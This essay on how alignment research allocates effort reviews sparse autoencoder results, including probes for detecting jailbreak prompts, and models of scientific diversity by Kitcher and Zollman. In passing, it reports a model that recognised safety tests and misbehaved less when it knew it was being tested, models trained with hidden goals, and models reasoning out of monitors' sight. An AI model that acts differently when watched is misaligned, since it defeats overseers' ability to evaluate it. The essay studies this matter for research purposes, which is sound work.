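In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, recognising when a user wants something harmful. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, as Rosenblatt's response units did with their signals. A probe can learn misleading cues from its training examples. The team expected a probe limited to a few of the autoencoder's features to learn fewer such cues, and so do better on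 unfamiliar prompts.

The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some containing "jailbreaks" (tricks to make a model comply with a harmful request), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks. The ordinary probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used at least five of the autoencoder's features did almost as well on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations helped but did not close the gap. The team made fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had somewhat over-invested in them.

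Other studies had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in several uses where SAEs had looked promising. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, researchers who "really wanted SAEs to win" recalled that each apparent gain disappeared once they found a strong method to compare it with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known, and the SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the DeepMind test and Kantamneni's paper, so those two results are not fully independent, but Korznikov's team was separate.

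The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the DeepMind test was poor. He argued that even an autoencoder that found every concept perfectly might not beat an ordinary probe, because the probe learns from labelled examples of exactly what it has to detect. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the probe could use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on several failed applications, and that if autoencoders were so good, it should not be this hard to find uses for them. Marks was right about what a single test could show, but the repeated failures were a good reason to move some people to other work.

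### Two changes of direction

By December 2025, Nanda and colleagues had dropped the goal of completely explaining a network. They wrote that for much of 2024 they had judged autoencoders by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, which was a poor guide to whether the method was useful. They now recommended measuring progress on practical tasks and trying simple methods first.

Their main example came from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave 0 per cent of the time, partly because it could detect when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted the internal pattern associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They learned something important with only a very incomplete understanding of the model. Autoencoders did no better than a simpler method of finding the pattern.

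Anthropic's interpretability team had also aimed to understand networks fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. Lindsey also gave two reasons unrelated to any failure: models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people need other ways to monitor them, and Anthropic needed help investigating real incidents in which its models had misbehaved.

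These changes are good evidence that the field is not deeply entrenched. The DeepMind team had spent much of a year on autoencoders, published a result that reflected badly on the method, and acted on it. Some researchers also kept working on autoencoders after the bad results. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new version of them in June, and *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* argues that they remain the best attempt so far to separate a model's concepts.

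The evidence against a weaker charge is less convincing. One commenter on Nanda's post, who had left interpretability out of a list of research problems in 2021, thought the outcome was foreseeable and blamed a "genius worship culture" for the approach's long dominance. The teams that changed direction also kept their staff and chose their own new projects, so the change does not show that a rival group could have obtained the money. And a method with measurable results is easier to give up than a belief about what superintelligent machines will want, which no experiment has directly tested.

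Researchers also risk giving up too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. He reports that people could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model, but of 99 to 100 per cent after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. He thinks researchers can now study neurons directly. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished designs. But Cammarata had believed in superposition himself, and if he is right, the field became pessimistic partly because of a mistake about a few early models.

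### Dividing the work

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher explained why a scientific community may need people to work on theories that most of its members think are wrong. Each person might reasonably choose the most promising approach, but if everyone does, nobody is working on an alternative in case it fails.

Suppose ten researchers can work on approach A or approach B, and at most one can succeed. With unlimited effort, A would have a 60 per cent chance and B a 30 per cent chance. Each additional researcher on an approach closes half the remaining gap to that maximum, so n people on A have a success chance of 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), and n people on B have 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ).

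| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that either succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% |
| 9 | 1 | 75% |
| 8 | 2 | 82% |
| 7 | 3 | 86% |
| 6 | 4 | 87% |

The first person to switch to B adds 15 percentage points, because the tenth person on A was adding almost nothing.

Kitcher noticed that ambition can produce such a division without anyone planning it. If the researchers on the successful approach are equally likely to get the credit, each of ten people on A has a 6 per cent chance, while a lone researcher on B has 15 per cent. People will keep switching until seven are on A and three on B, which is almost the best arrangement. But if colleagues give half as much credit for a success with B, only one person will work on B. A field can therefore lose most of its diversity by undervaluing the minority's work, without forbidding it.

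### When sharing results does harm

Researchers can also give up on a good approach because they all see the same discouraging results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated this in a 2007 paper and found that a community is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about one another's results.

In a simple version of his model, everyone knows that method A works half the time. Method B works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and the true figure is 60. Six researchers sit in a ring, and in each round they each make ten trials of whichever method they think is better. At the start, researchers 1 and 4, who sit opposite each other, think there is a 65 per cent chance that B is better, and the other four think the chance is 40 per cent.

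By Bayes' rule, each success with B multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Researcher 1 is unlucky and has three successes and seven failures, which divides the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5. Researcher 4 has six successes and four failures, which multiplies them by 1.5², or 2.25. The table shows what each researcher then believes if everyone sees both results, and what each believes if researchers see only their own and their two neighbours' results.

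| Researcher | Before | Everyone sees everything | Only neighbours share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 45% | 27% |
| 2 and 6 | 40% | 23% | 12% |
| 3 and 5 | 40% | 23% | 60% |
| 4 | 65% | 45% | 81% |

If all six researchers see every result, they all now prefer A. They learn nothing about B by using A, so they never discover their mistake. If they share results only with their neighbours, researchers 3, 4 and 5 will use B in the next round, and their results will probably persuade the others in time.

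Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that this benefit appears only under narrow conditions. Zollman had made the methods almost equally good, with success rates of 50 and 50.1 per cent. Rosenstock and colleagues tried wider gaps, larger communities and more trials per round, running at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. Limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and a tiny difference between the methods. Otherwise it slowed everyone down. In their 2016 preprint, they called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". The example above has a wide gap, so it shows how the effect works but not how often it happens. With a true success rate of 60 per cent, a researcher would get three or fewer successes in ten trials only about one time in 18.

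Alignment research meets some of these conditions, since many of its specialities are small and a single experiment may tell researchers little. But it differs from the model, where everyone can see whether a method worked. When DeepMind's team measured how well autoencoders rebuilt activations, neither more data of the same kind nor secrecy would have shown whether the autoencoders were useful. In Zollman's later work, a community can also preserve diversity if some members hold opinions that are hard to change. A field can get the same benefit by paying a few people to continue with an unpopular approach, while everyone still publishes their results.

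### Stating in advance when to stop

Researchers could write down in advance what result would lead them to end a programme, which would make a failure harder to explain away. DeepMind's team did something similar by predicting how autoencoders would perform before testing them. Nanda and colleagues now try to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working. They advise others to set a time limit for open-ended exploration and to extend it at most once unless they have found a practical test.

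Such rules could have ended neural network research in the 1960s, when Widrow's group had tried for years to train two layers and failed. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a fundamental fault is extremely hard to tell from one that somebody will fix. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes another criticism, that methods which raise a score will survive at the expense of those that produce understanding. Nanda and colleagues answer that the test can itself measure understanding. In one such test, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other teams to find it.

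A stopping rule works best if it ends a grant or moves most of a team to other work, while leaving a few people to continue. Mathematical theories of agency need longer deadlines than experiments do, but their supporters could still say what they expect to prove in five years and how the results would apply to a real system.

### Reserving money for minority approaches

Kitcher's is the clearest argument for a reserved fund. In the example, moving one-tenth of the researchers raised the chance of success from 60 to 75 per cent. The fund would need its own rules for choosing projects, because ordinary reviewers tend to mark down novel proposals. Nanda and colleagues, who want more practical work overall, agree that some fraction of the field should ideally do curiosity-driven research.

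Minority approaches are hard to define, because almost anyone with an unpopular idea can claim to have one. A fund that renews every grant will also create small entrenched programmes of its own. The fund could ask applicants for evidence that few people are working on their idea and a reason why it might succeed where the main approach fails, then limit each grant to a few years. Reviewers would need to think the idea worth testing, but they would not have to believe it.

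### Outside reviewers

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside universities, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. One of these is the habit of asking whether a simpler method would do as well, which outside reviewers could restore. A statistician can ask for that comparison without having an opinion about superintelligence, and this kind of comparison exposed the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders.

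Outsiders are less reliable judges of whether a whole field should exist, as Lighthill's report showed. They also bring loyalties from their own disciplines. It would be sensible to ask them about specific experiments, and to include researchers who study present-day harms, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend. But much of the relevant work uses private models, so these reviewers would need data that laboratories often keep secret.

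### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together, agree beforehand what each result would mean, and publish the outcome jointly. Marks and the DeepMind team argued about the right test only after the results were out. If they had designed it together, they could have included both the original test and Marks's version, in which people select the features. Cammarata and supporters of sparse autoencoders could collaborate this way now. Each side could explain the same model with its own method, predict how the model will behave on new inputs, and let a third party score the predictions.

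Tests designed jointly by rivals are probably the best remedy for disputes about methods, because the losing side can't easily reject a test it helped to design. They are less useful when people disagree about events that may be decades away. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, months of discussion left AI specialists further apart on when advanced AI would arrive. Even in such disputes, opponents can sometimes identify an earlier result that they would interpret differently, and test that.

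### The case for concentration

All these remedies take people or time from the main programmes, and some researchers think time is short. Nanda and colleagues argue for practical work partly because they think AGI could arrive fairly soon. If it does, they expect the first dangerous systems to resemble current models, so a theory that needs ten years of work may come too late to help.

A critic replied in the comments that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that planning only for the next ten years would have discouraged such work. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both may be right, since a field can depend mostly on small improvements and still need an occasional new theory.

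The example of ten researchers can show how much a deadline should matter. Suppose approach B takes so long that it can help only if powerful AI arrives late, and the chance of that is 20 per cent. The first person on B now adds three percentage points instead of 15. But moving that person from A loses less than a tenth of a point, so the move is still worthwhile. The best division becomes seven on A and three on B, which is only slightly more concentrated than before.

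That result depends on the tenth person on A adding almost nothing. If each of the ten instead added six points, moving one to B would lose six points and gain three, so everyone should stay on A. Short timelines therefore justify concentrating researchers on the main programme when it is short of people and the alternative is slow. They are a poor reason to add a hundredth researcher to a method when the last fifty made little difference, or to abandon an alternative that could give results within a year. AI agents may also make small programmes cheaper by running many of their experiments, but these programmes would still need computing power and someone to judge the results.
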